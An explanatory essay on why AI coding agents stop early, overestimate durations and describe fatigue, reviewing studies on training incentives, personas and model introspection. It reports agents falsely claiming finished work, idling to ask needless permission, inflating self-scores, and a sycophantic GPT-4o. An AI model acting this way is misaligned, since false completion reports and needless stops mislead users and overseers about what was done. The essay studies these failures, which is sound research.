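Anthropic attributes the problems to a setting, a bug and a prompt, not to the models themselves. Of the three, the lower default reasoning effort is the best candidate for explaining early stopping. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and considerably faster. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see.

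But the link to early stopping is based mainly on timing. None of the three changes explains why Laurenzo's team noticed a decline as early as February. Agents can also stop early at high effort, as Fable 5.1 often did in AgentTime at its maximum reasoning setting. Counting stop-hook violations after 7 April, when Anthropic restored the higher default, would help show whether effort was the cause.

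### Different ways of stopping early

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert 40 configuration files to a new format, and comes back to find 25 converted. The agent's last message might be "25 of 40 files are done and 15 remain", "Shall I go on with the other 15?" or "All the files are converted". The agent has done the same work in each case, but the consequences for the user are quite different.

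If the agent accurately reports that 15 files remain, the user loses some time but can tell it to continue. The agent might even be right to stop, for example if the remaining files need a password that only the user has. An accurate report also makes it easy for another agent to take over the unfinished job, as happens in a context reset.

Asking for permission can also be sensible. An agent should probably ask before it deletes a customer database. But Lynch's agent sat idle all night over a much less important question, what to name a git branch. It could have chosen a name and mentioned it in its report, and Lynch could have changed it in seconds the next morning. It is worth stopping to ask when a wrong guess would be hard to undo, or when the answer would change much of the work that follows.

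A false claim that the work is complete is worse, because the user doesn't know there is anything left to do. In Stuart Russell's example, the agent said it had reviewed 80 files after opening only 11. Lynch says that when he started using coding agents in February 2025, they often declared a task finished when they had barely begun it.

A false claim of completion can have different causes. If the record of which files the agent opened is still in the context window, the claim contradicts information the model can still read. If compaction has replaced that record with "reviewed the files and noted the main problems", the model may be unable to tell that it skipped 69 of them, and a real limit would then have contributed to the false claim. The published account of Russell's example isn't detailed enough to show which happened.

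One way to catch false claims is to have something other than the working agent decide when the job is done. In Anthropic's harness, a second agent tested the application by clicking through it as a user would. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. If the result fell short, the first agent had to fix it. The second agent was too lenient at first and needed several rounds of adjustment.

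An agent can also finish everything it planned and still do too little. When Anthropic removed the agent that expanded a short request into a detailed plan, the coding agent set itself a smaller job and built an application with fewer features. A user who asks for "a game maker" may not notice the missing features, because the request didn't list them.

Refusals also look like early stops in a log. GPT-6 Astra declined a task that involved matching faces between photos all three times Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran it in Claude Code, and two of those runs ended in under a minute. It did the same task in Codex. Counting these refusals as failures to keep working would be misleading.

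### Does stopping early cost anything?

If an agent stops when more work wouldn't improve the result, the user loses nothing and gets an answer sooner. This seems to have been common in AgentTime. Astra usually scored the same on a task at the longest and shortest requested working times, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found the same pattern for Fable and Sol. The longer request raised the score on only 23 to 25% of tasks, depending on the agent.

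The share of tasks that improved was nearly the same for all three agents, even though Astra used most of the additional time and Fable used little of it. If too little work had been the main limit on their scores, Astra should have improved on far more tasks than Fable did.

These figures probably understate the value of longer work in some cases. About half of the 222 tasks have all-or-nothing scores, so an agent that went from solving a third of a task to solving most of it would get zero both times. The figures also count how many tasks improved, not by how much. On the OSWorld desktop task where Fable's score rose from 36% to 100%, stopping early clearly lowered the score, although luck may have played a part because there was only one run at each length.

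When the researchers ran the same exam questions in two harnesses, Fable wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code, with no sign that the extra text helped. It answered 43 of 54 correctly in Codex and 48 of 54 in Claude Code, a difference small enough to be chance. In two of the Codex runs, Fable reasoned and then ended without giving an answer.

Further work is more likely to help when an agent gets new information about what is wrong. Anthropic asked a single agent, and then the harness with separate planning and testing agents, to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game. The extra money paid for planning and testing as well as a longer run, so the comparison doesn't show what the single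 agent would have produced if it had kept going.

Even with regular feedback, later versions weren't always better. In Anthropic's work on website designs, the agent revised each design 5 to 15 times in response to criticism. The designs tended to improve, but the author regularly preferred a version from the middle of the series over the final one.

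## Which parts of training could produce these habits?

Anthropic saw early wrap-ups in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in Opus 4.5 in the same harness, so the newer model's development either removed the habit or never introduced it. *Scaling Managed Agents* doesn't say what made the difference. Developers publish little about how they train their models, and most explanations of these habits are inferences from how the models behave.

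### Human durations in the training text

A base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). If the text is a ticket that reads "Move the customer records to the new database. Estimate:", the most probable continuation is whatever engineers usually write there, which might well be "3 weeks".

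Many plans, tickets and schedules list how long tasks take people. Far fewer documents record how long a language model took, and those describe earlier models, because a model can't do tasks until its pretraining is over. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a model learns human task durations from training but has no access to its own speed.

A model learns the durations people write down, so it can overestimate its own tasks even though people tend to underestimate theirs. A person's overoptimistic "three days" is still more than a hundred times too long for an agent that needs ten minutes.

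Pretraining could also explain why agents talk about pausing, since people write about needing to pause late in long work logs. It could make "I'll do the rest tomorrow" a natural way to end a message. These predictions are weaker because people also write about working through the night.

The best evidence for this route is that models' estimates change when the question names a person instead of the model. But the two small open models in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* tended to underestimate their own times, although they too learned from human text. OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.79 times the actual duration on easy jobs but 0.39 times on very hard ones, which suggests they grew too little as jobs got longer. So human text doesn't always lead to overestimates, at least for jobs that take seconds. Project plans rarely include jobs that short, so this is a poor test of where estimates like "two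 weeks" come from.

Newer training text also contains a lot of writing by and about AI systems. If it includes logs of agents finishing features in minutes, later models might give shorter estimates without any effort by their developers. Later models could also pick up the habit of quoting weeks from earlier agents instead of from people, if the text includes many plans with such estimates.

### The assistant as a character

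Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a role. The prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018. An agent's estimate of three weeks can similarly be read as the answer that the developer it is imitating would give.

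The paper covers only base models, whereas coding agents have had extensive post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to assistants such as Claude. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It credits the general idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan.

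Some of their evidence comes from assistants making statements that are true of people but not of software. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Assistants also say they are "taking another look" at code, which is closer to a coding agent saying it wants to reflect.

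Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward it for expressing emotions such as distress or joy. They think it more likely that Claude expresses them because it expects a human in the Assistant's position to do so. Their account is useful because it comes from the company that trained Claude, but it covers emotions, not time estimates or requests to pause. They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. A display learned from people may therefore accompany worse work, though this doesn't show that one causes the other.

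Evidence from inside the models also supports this account. In work that Marks and colleagues summarise, Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. If the Assistant is partly modelled on such people, it might also take on their habit of planning in weeks. However, Lu's findings concern character in general, not durations.

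### Problems with the character account

It isn't clear which kind of character an agent would imitate. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant also draws on AIs in fiction. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model said its goal was making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. But fictional computers tend to be fast and tireless. An Assistant modelled on them would promise to finish a feature in seconds and never suggest a break, so the account predicts estimates of weeks only if the model imitates human developers.

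The account can also explain behaviour that isn't human-like. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect and then took that back. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying, and failing, to combine conflicting ideas of how the Assistant behaves. They may be right, but because the account can explain both human-like and alien remarks, any single remark gives it little support. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour counts as evidence.

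*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account as roughly true for the sake of argument but calls it incomplete. It gives the example of a model that answers, writes "wait", tries again from scratch, and eventually picks the best attempt. This simple reasoning routine doesn't need a character, though a character could affect which answers the model suggests and picks.

If saying "wait" leads an agent to make a useful check, reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, should make it more common. An agent that ends its turn with a promise to reflect gets no such benefit, so training that rewards finished tasks should discourage these promises unless something else rewards them.

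The account would also be weaker if reinforcement learning taught models mostly new behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level this way, without human games to imitate. For language models, they cite mixed results. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, while another found that small models learned to solve chess puzzles they apparently couldn't solve before. Post-training grew substantially in 2025. Their impression is that the account predicted behaviour as well as before, but they think this could change.

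A model's own tendencies can also show through a role. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters in stories, then compared each choice with what the model did without the character. In three out of four choices, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where they differed, the model was more cautious, holding back where the character would have pressed on. This caution could help explain why some agents stop to ask permission, but the default may itself be the Assistant role, with caution learned in post-training.

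Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the models people talk to can be understood as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, a phrase learned from people could still express some state of the agent.

### Demonstrations and ratings

Developers often post-train a model on sample answers written for it and on ratings of its own answers. A rater comparing two plans usually can't see how long the agent would take to carry them out. The rater may find "three weeks, in four phases" professional and "twelve minutes" glib, and such ratings would reinforce the human timescales the model learned in pretraining. Raters might also prefer an agent that checks in politely before continuing, which could teach the model to offer pauses or stop when it doesn't need to.

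Training on ratings can produce habits that a company doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within four days because the model agreed with users too readily, and it traced the problem to its own training procedure. Inflated schedules and needless check-ins could arise in the same way, but the companies' accounts of early stopping described so far include no comparable admission.

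Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Marks and colleagues, training makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the rewarded answer. In their main example, a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. By the same logic, rewarding an agent for asking before it deletes a database might make it hesitant to name a git branch. If so, the effect should shrink when the training prompts explicitly ask it to check first.

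### Rewards that favour finishing early

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct route to early stopping, because developers may want to limit how many tokens an agent uses. Suppose the reward is *s* − *λn*, where *s* is the chance of success, *n* the number of tokens in thousands, and *λ* the penalty per thousand. In this invented example, more work always helps a little:

| Tokens used | Chance of success | Reward with *λ* = 0 | Reward with *λ* = 0.001 | Reward with *λ* = 0.003 |
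|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | **0.68** |
| 80,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.80** | 0.64 |
| 160,000 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Without a penalty, the agent does best by using 160,000 tokens. With the smaller penalty, it does best by stopping at 80,000, and with the larger one, at 40,000, even though it could continue and would succeed more often if it did. This habit becomes a problem when the agent carries it over to harder jobs, where the extra work would have been worth much more.

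A time limit or a cap on tokens could have a similar effect. If training cuts off every attempt at 100,000 tokens and gives no reward for unfinished work, the agent benefits from wrapping up before then. If it can see a count of its remaining tokens, it could learn to wrap up as that number shrinks. Otherwise, it might learn to stop when the transcript reaches a certain length, and it would then stop at that length even in a larger context window.

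The second possibility fits Cognition's experience with Sonnet 4.5 better, since a larger window stopped the shortcuts even though Devin never used the added space. It would also fit the model's tendency to underestimate how much room it had left. If a model loses the whole reward when it runs out of room but only a little when it finishes early, underestimating is the safer mistake. But this shows only that a cap could produce context anxiety, not that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 with one.

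Time limits are common enough in coding tasks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had to remove them from the benchmarks they used. Agents trained on similar tasks with the limits left in place would get plenty of practice at finishing early.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite two projects that trained models to control how long they work. L1 used reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, and Timely Machine rewarded models for using all of a time budget measured in seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that similar training, with an emphasis on instructions about duration, explains why GPT-6 Astra controls its working time well. They also expect larger models to get better at controlling their time, since larger models already control their reasoning better, so Astra may not have needed special training.

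Rewarding an agent for using all its allotted time could also teach it to sleep until the time is up, as Astra sometimes did, though Astra's instructions alone could explain that.

None of these rewards would directly create inflated forecasts, because they depend on how long the agent works, not what it predicts. They also wouldn't teach an agent to say "good stopping point." An agent could have learned to stop from the reward and learned that excuse from human text.

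### Training in care for the user

Anthropic says it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically and to have good character. This training could explain the bedtime messages, but it doesn't obviously explain long time estimates or stopping work. It could lead an agent to say that it needs rest only if the concern for users generalized to the agent itself.

Anthropic also says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Claude might therefore tell people to go to bed because people tell each other to, even without any training about wellbeing. Training about wellbeing could produce the same message, so comparing versions of Claude from before and after that training would help separate the two explanations.

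Developers could also train a model not to mention needing a pause, but it might still stop just as early, and it would be harder to supervise if it no longer gave a reason. Marks and colleagues warn of a similar problem with training assistants to deny having emotions, because the model may learn that the Assistant has emotions and is hiding them.

### What differences between models suggest

A habit that several models share likely comes from something they have in common, such as human-written text. Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra come from two companies, yet all had a median forecast of 15 minutes in the AgentTime study. Fable 5 and Sol also both gave much longer estimates for people than for themselves. But companies also use similar post-training methods, so a shared habit doesn't have to come from pretraining.

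Differences between models point more towards post-training. Among OpenAI's models, Astra followed requested working times much better than Sol, and Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish where Opus 4.5 didn't. All four have presumably been trained on many human plans and sign-offs, so training on such text can't be enough to make a model stop early.

Still, these comparisons can't show which change removed a habit, because each pair of models may differ in size, pretraining text and several stages of post-training.

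### The "winter break" of 2023

An earlier complaint about lazy models shows how easily people can offer a plausible explanation based on training text before they have the evidence for it. In late 2023, users noticed that ChatGPT was refusing to complete tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes OpenAI's reply that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into fixing the problem. Mike Swoopskee, a user quoted by Science Times (2023), suggested that the model might have learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

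Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave the model the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May, and 477 times with one that set it in December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, about 5% shorter. By his calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

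Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths didn't follow the bell-shaped distribution that Lynch's statistical test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. According to CIO Dive, some other users had trouble reproducing the result.

Arawjo's failure to find the effect is stronger evidence against it than his objection to the test, because with 477 answers in each group the test is usually reliable even if the distribution is uneven. A more basic problem is that the experiment compared only two dates on a single task, and small changes to a prompt can alter the length of an answer. Nobody could tell whether December was special without testing other months. Even if it was, giving a 5% shorter answer is quite different from refusing to finish a task, and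 the result wouldn't show that the model had learned about holidays.

Unintended changes to the models could also explain the new complaints more simply, without involving the season. Earlier that year, James Zou and other researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting significantly worse over time in some cases, and Zou connected the complaints with such changes.

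Like the winter-break theory, the explanation for two-week estimates is that the model writes what people write. The explanation for the estimates is better supported, because researchers tested it by changing whose time the question asked about. The explanations for early stops and requests to pause still need a similar test.

### Experiments that could settle it

Comparing a base model with its finished version is the most direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Marks and colleagues did this for preferences between tasks. They wrote a message in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, then had the model continue the message with the result. In one example, heads led to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the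 message, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, so the preference had come from post-training.

The same comparison would work for time estimates. Researchers could give the base model and the finished version the same unfinished plan, with a blank after "Estimated time:", and vary whether the plan names an engineering team, a coding agent or nobody. If the base model already estimates weeks when the plan names nobody, pretraining is enough to explain the habit, but if only the finished version does, post-training added it. For early stopping, researchers could give both versions the same half-finished agent log and compare the probability each assigns to a closing message as the next line. This would work even though the base model might be too unreliable to run as an agent.

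Changing the training text would test the cause more directly. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, but divide every duration in software plans by 100 in the second model's copy. If the estimates come from those plans, then after identical post-training the second model should estimate about 48 minutes for a job that the first puts at two working weeks. Removing the durations would show how a model estimates without them. Marks and colleagues report a related experiment on AI behaviour in general, in which Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text describing badly behaved AI systems and got a worse-behaved assistant, while more descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect.

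A cheaper version of this experiment would not require pretraining a new model. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers could similarly train an agent on statements that coding agents finish most features in minutes, then ask it for a plan. If its estimates shrink and it also takes on more work before checking in, that would support the idea that long estimates make agents do less.

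Training on measured runtimes would show whether the errors are correctable, though not where they came from. After each job, the reward would depend on how close the model's forecast was to the measured time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* leaves training with timing signals to future work. The BAGEN researchers have done something similar with tokens and found large gains on the training task but much less success on others. Forecasts in minutes would also go out of date whenever the model's speed changed.

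To test what causes early stopping, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks, each with a different condition: no length penalty, a small penalty, a large penalty, a hidden cutoff, or a cutoff with a visible countdown. They could then give every copy longer jobs and a larger context window, and compare when each stops. A developer that has saved copies of a model from successive stages of post-training could learn much of this without more training, by running them all on the same jobs and finding the stage at which they begin to stop early.

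## Do an agent's statements about its limits report anything inside it?

The Replit agent in *Implementation timeline accuracy* said it had been estimating for a human developer, but only after its user told it, "You are an AI developer. Give me a more accurate time assessment." Its new estimate was still too long.

The agent's explanation may well be correct, since models give much longer estimates for people than for themselves. But the agent's saying so is hardly evidence. The user had just told the agent that it was an AI developer, which suggests an obvious contrast with human developers. The agent could also have learned from its training text that estimates in days usually describe people's work. Another model that had played no part in the first estimate could have read the same conversation and written the same sentence.

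The agent may also have been agreeing with whatever the user implied. To check, someone could challenge the same estimate with a different reason, such as "You've included time for code review." If the agent then says it did, its explanations follow the user's hints.

### What counts as introspection?

A model's report about itself is introspective if the state it describes causes the report and the model isn't just drawing on general knowledge or the visible transcript. An agent that writes "I keep going round in circles" after five failed patches may be right, but a user could reach the same conclusion by reading the transcript.

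*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state as its own before describing it. To explain this last condition, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that has become the most likely next word. The answer would be accurate and have an internal cause, but the model needn't have recognised anything about itself.

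An agent's "I need to step back" could arise in the same way. A transcript full of errors makes the phrase more likely, and the agent writes it without assessing whether it needs to reflect.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model knows things about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from examples. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their answer to a certain prompt would be, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. Then they gave each model the actual prompt in a separate session and checked whether its prediction was right.

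At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o likewise scored 49.4% on itself, while Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

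In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions wouldn't have changed like this if they had come from a memorised description of its old behaviour.

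*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possible explanation for such results, which is that two models with different training or built-in tendencies may each predict their own behaviour more easily without introspecting. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model briefly simulates its answer and then works out the property it was asked about. That would give it information an outsider lacks, but only about answers short enough to simulate.

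This limit matters for time estimates. Even after training, the models couldn't beat the simple baseline when predicting the length of their own responses, and they failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Forecasting a coding agent's runtime is much harder than predicting a single character of text, because the runtime depends on thousands of tokens the agent hasn't yet written and on the results of tools it hasn't yet used.

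For some habits, asking the model has no advantage over observing it. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's response with 76.5% accuracy. Similarly, a record of when an agent has stopped before might predict its next stop better than the agent can.

### Can a model detect a change inside itself?

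Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, directly changed models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it was answering an unrelated question. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one.

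Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. Injecting the same concepts also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

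The model failed most trials, however. When Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied detecting anything, though the concept had clearly affected its answer: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even when the model correctly named a concept, it often added descriptions of how the thought felt. Lindsey couldn't verify these descriptions and thinks the model may have invented them.

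Another of his experiments is closer to asking an agent why it gave an estimate. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. This suggests that a model can draw on its earlier internal states when judging whether it meant to write something. In principle, an agent could do the same when a user questions its estimate. But the injection also led the model to claim it had meant to write a word that Lindsey had inserted. And even if an agent could recognise "three weeks" as its own answer, that wouldn't tell it how it had arrived at the estimate.

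The wording of the question matters too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to expect an injected thought on half of the trials. Lindsey also asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. A user who asks an agent whether it is struggling may therefore get a yes when nothing is wrong.

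### Is it only detecting that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising a change to its internal state. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's basic result had held in two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both often labelled the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts too. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

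Singh and colleagues argue that a correct "yes" doesn't establish that a model can introspect. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and its reports would be accurate without any deeper self-monitoring. They don't claim that models are incapable of introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Lederman and Mahowald make a related criticism in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), arguing that models can detect that an anomaly occurred but can't identify the injected concept. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, only appeared to detect anomalies, because injections increased its tendency to say "yes" just as much when the question was something like "Can humans breathe underwater?"

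*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can be introspective, provided that the internal change causes the report through an internal route and the model doesn't translate that change directly into an answer. The disagreement is partly about what to call this ability. Either way, an agent that can tell only that something is odd can't tell its user whether it is short of context, stuck on a bug or reacting to a strange prompt.

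A model's denial isn't reliable either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs weakened in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. So an agent that says it has no difficulty continuing may have learned to answer that way regardless of its internal state.

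### What this means for time, tiredness and reflection

These experiments concern single words, short answers and artificial changes to activations. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi describes models' introspective abilities as narrow and brittle, which seems right. None of the experiments involved asking a model whether it was tired or needed to think for longer.

A report also can't be introspective unless the state it describes exists. A model has no internal clock, so its claims to have worked for two hours or to be tired from hours of use can't be introspective. Its internal state could still change as the transcript grows, and an agent might describe that change as tiredness, but the report would then be about the effects of a long text rather than a need for rest.

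A claim to need more reflection is more likely to report something internal, because a model may have information about how uncertain it is. Binder and colleagues review earlier studies in which models predicted whether they would answer factual questions correctly. Several found that this ability carried over, at least partly, to new kinds of questions. An agent's "I should check this again" could therefore reflect real uncertainty about an answer. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents make such remarks more often before mistakes, and whether further reasoning helps more after these remarks than at other times. They should also have another model try to predict the mistakes from the same transcript, to see whether the uncertainty is obvious from the text alone.

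### How agents explain their estimates

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 for one-sentence explanations of its time estimates and classified the answers by whether they named a person, mentioned ability or described the steps of the work. When explaining an estimate for a human professional, Fable 5 occasionally named the person who had first completed the task, but when explaining an estimate of its own time, it listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI agent.

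A list of steps can sound convincing without explaining the estimate. Suppose an agent says a feature will take two hours because it must change the database, write an endpoint and add tests. A human developer would have to take the same steps. The list explains why the feature takes longer than fixing a typo, but not why each step should take forty minutes rather than two minutes.

The Replit agent, by contrast, mentioned the difference between humans and AI, but only after the user did. The two cases involve different agents and questions, so comparing them can't establish that the user's hint caused the explanation. The contrast is still a reason to ask an agent for an explanation before suggesting one.

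### How agents grade their own work

The scores agents give their own programs show a similar problem. In the early ProgramBench study, the prompt told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to estimate a score from their "own sense of effort" before stopping. In the later study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "How well did you do?" after the models had finished.

The later pair's average errors come from *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. Adding each agent's average error to its average real score gives a rough idea of what it usually answered:

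| Agent | Average real score | Average error, in percentage points | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | about 20 too high | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | about 20 too high | about 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 7 too high | about 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8% | 11 to 15 too low | about 82 to 86% |

The real averages differ by 36 points, but the implied self-scores differ by only about 9. Opus 5 may therefore look modest mainly because it did very well but scored itself in the eighties. It gave itself 86% on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The calculation assumes that the published averages cover the same runs, which may not be exactly true.

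Small average errors can also hide large individual ones. Sol overestimated its scores by only 7 points on average, but it sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50%. Sol and Opus 5 did both give themselves lower scores for their failed attempts at PHP, so the agents' self-assigned scores weren't completely fixed.

Asking an agent to grade its own program only partly tests introspection, because the official tests measure the code, not the model's state. An agent could have an accurate sense of its own confidence and still overlook a bug. To find out whether the agent knows more about its work than an outside reader could, researchers could give another model the same transcript and program and ask for a score. If the other model's scores were just as accurate, the agent would have little or no advantage from being the author.

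### Imitation, internal states and feelings

The simplest explanation for an agent's talk of strain is that it imitates people. Lindsey points out that models learn from many examples of people describing their thoughts, so they have a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not they are. According to the persona account, a model would use it because it is playing a human-like assistant, which would talk about itself as a person does.

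A phrase that an agent learned from people can still carry information about the agent. Suppose a long run of failed tests produces an internal pattern that makes an agent more likely both to take shortcuts and to write "I'm overwhelmed". The user could then treat the phrase as a warning about shortcuts. The pattern would function somewhat like strain because of its effect on the agent's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's panicked remarks while playing Pokémon, which tended to accompany worse reasoning, might be an example.

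Even if such a pattern affects an agent's behaviour, the agent may not be able to report it. Singh and colleagues make this distinction about concepts in general. In Lindsey's "ocean" trial, for example, the concept affected what the model wrote, but the model denied detecting it. An agent could therefore be in a state that makes it cut corners and still say it is doing fine.

Researchers could also mistake a representation of a topic for a state that works like strain. Lindsey asked a model to copy an unrelated sentence while "thinking about" aquariums, and found the pattern for aquariums in its activations. The pattern stayed above its usual level even when he told the model not to think about them. Finding a pattern for tiredness in an agent that is writing about tiredness would therefore be weak evidence of strain. Researchers would need to strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether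 that changed how often the agent stopped or took shortcuts, as well as what it said.

Whether the agent feels anything is a separate question. In some of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 described emotional reactions to injected concepts such as "shutdown", but he says the experiment can't show whether anything inside the model corresponded to them, and he makes no claim about subjective experience. A developer can test whether a pattern predicts early stopping without knowing whether the agent has feelings, and a positive result wouldn't answer that question.

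### What would make a report trustworthy?

Suppose an agent has used 120,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window and says it has 80,000 left. If the harness displays the count, the agent can read it there, so its statement is accurate and useful but not introspective.

To test for introspection, researchers would have to hide the token count from the agent and ask how many tokens it had used. Its answers should match the true number closely across many transcripts, including ones where the number of turns is a misleading guide to the token count. They should also be more accurate than those of another model that has read the same text and been trained on the same examples, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the agent may just be judging the length of the text.

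The researchers could then look for an internal pattern that grows with the length of the text and strengthen it without adding any text. If the agent's estimate rose, that would suggest the estimate depended on the pattern. They would also need a comparison like the one Singh and colleagues used, leaving the activations unchanged but stating in the prompt that the session has been very long. If the estimate rose just as much and the agent couldn't tell the two cases apart, it might be reacting to any sign of a long session.

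Even an agent that passed all these tests would know only how many tokens it had used. If the service ran the same model with a million-token limit, the agent would have 880,000 tokens left after reading the same text. Its activations would be the same under either limit unless the text revealed which one applied. The agent therefore couldn't work out by introspection how many tokens remained, and the harness would have to supply the limit.
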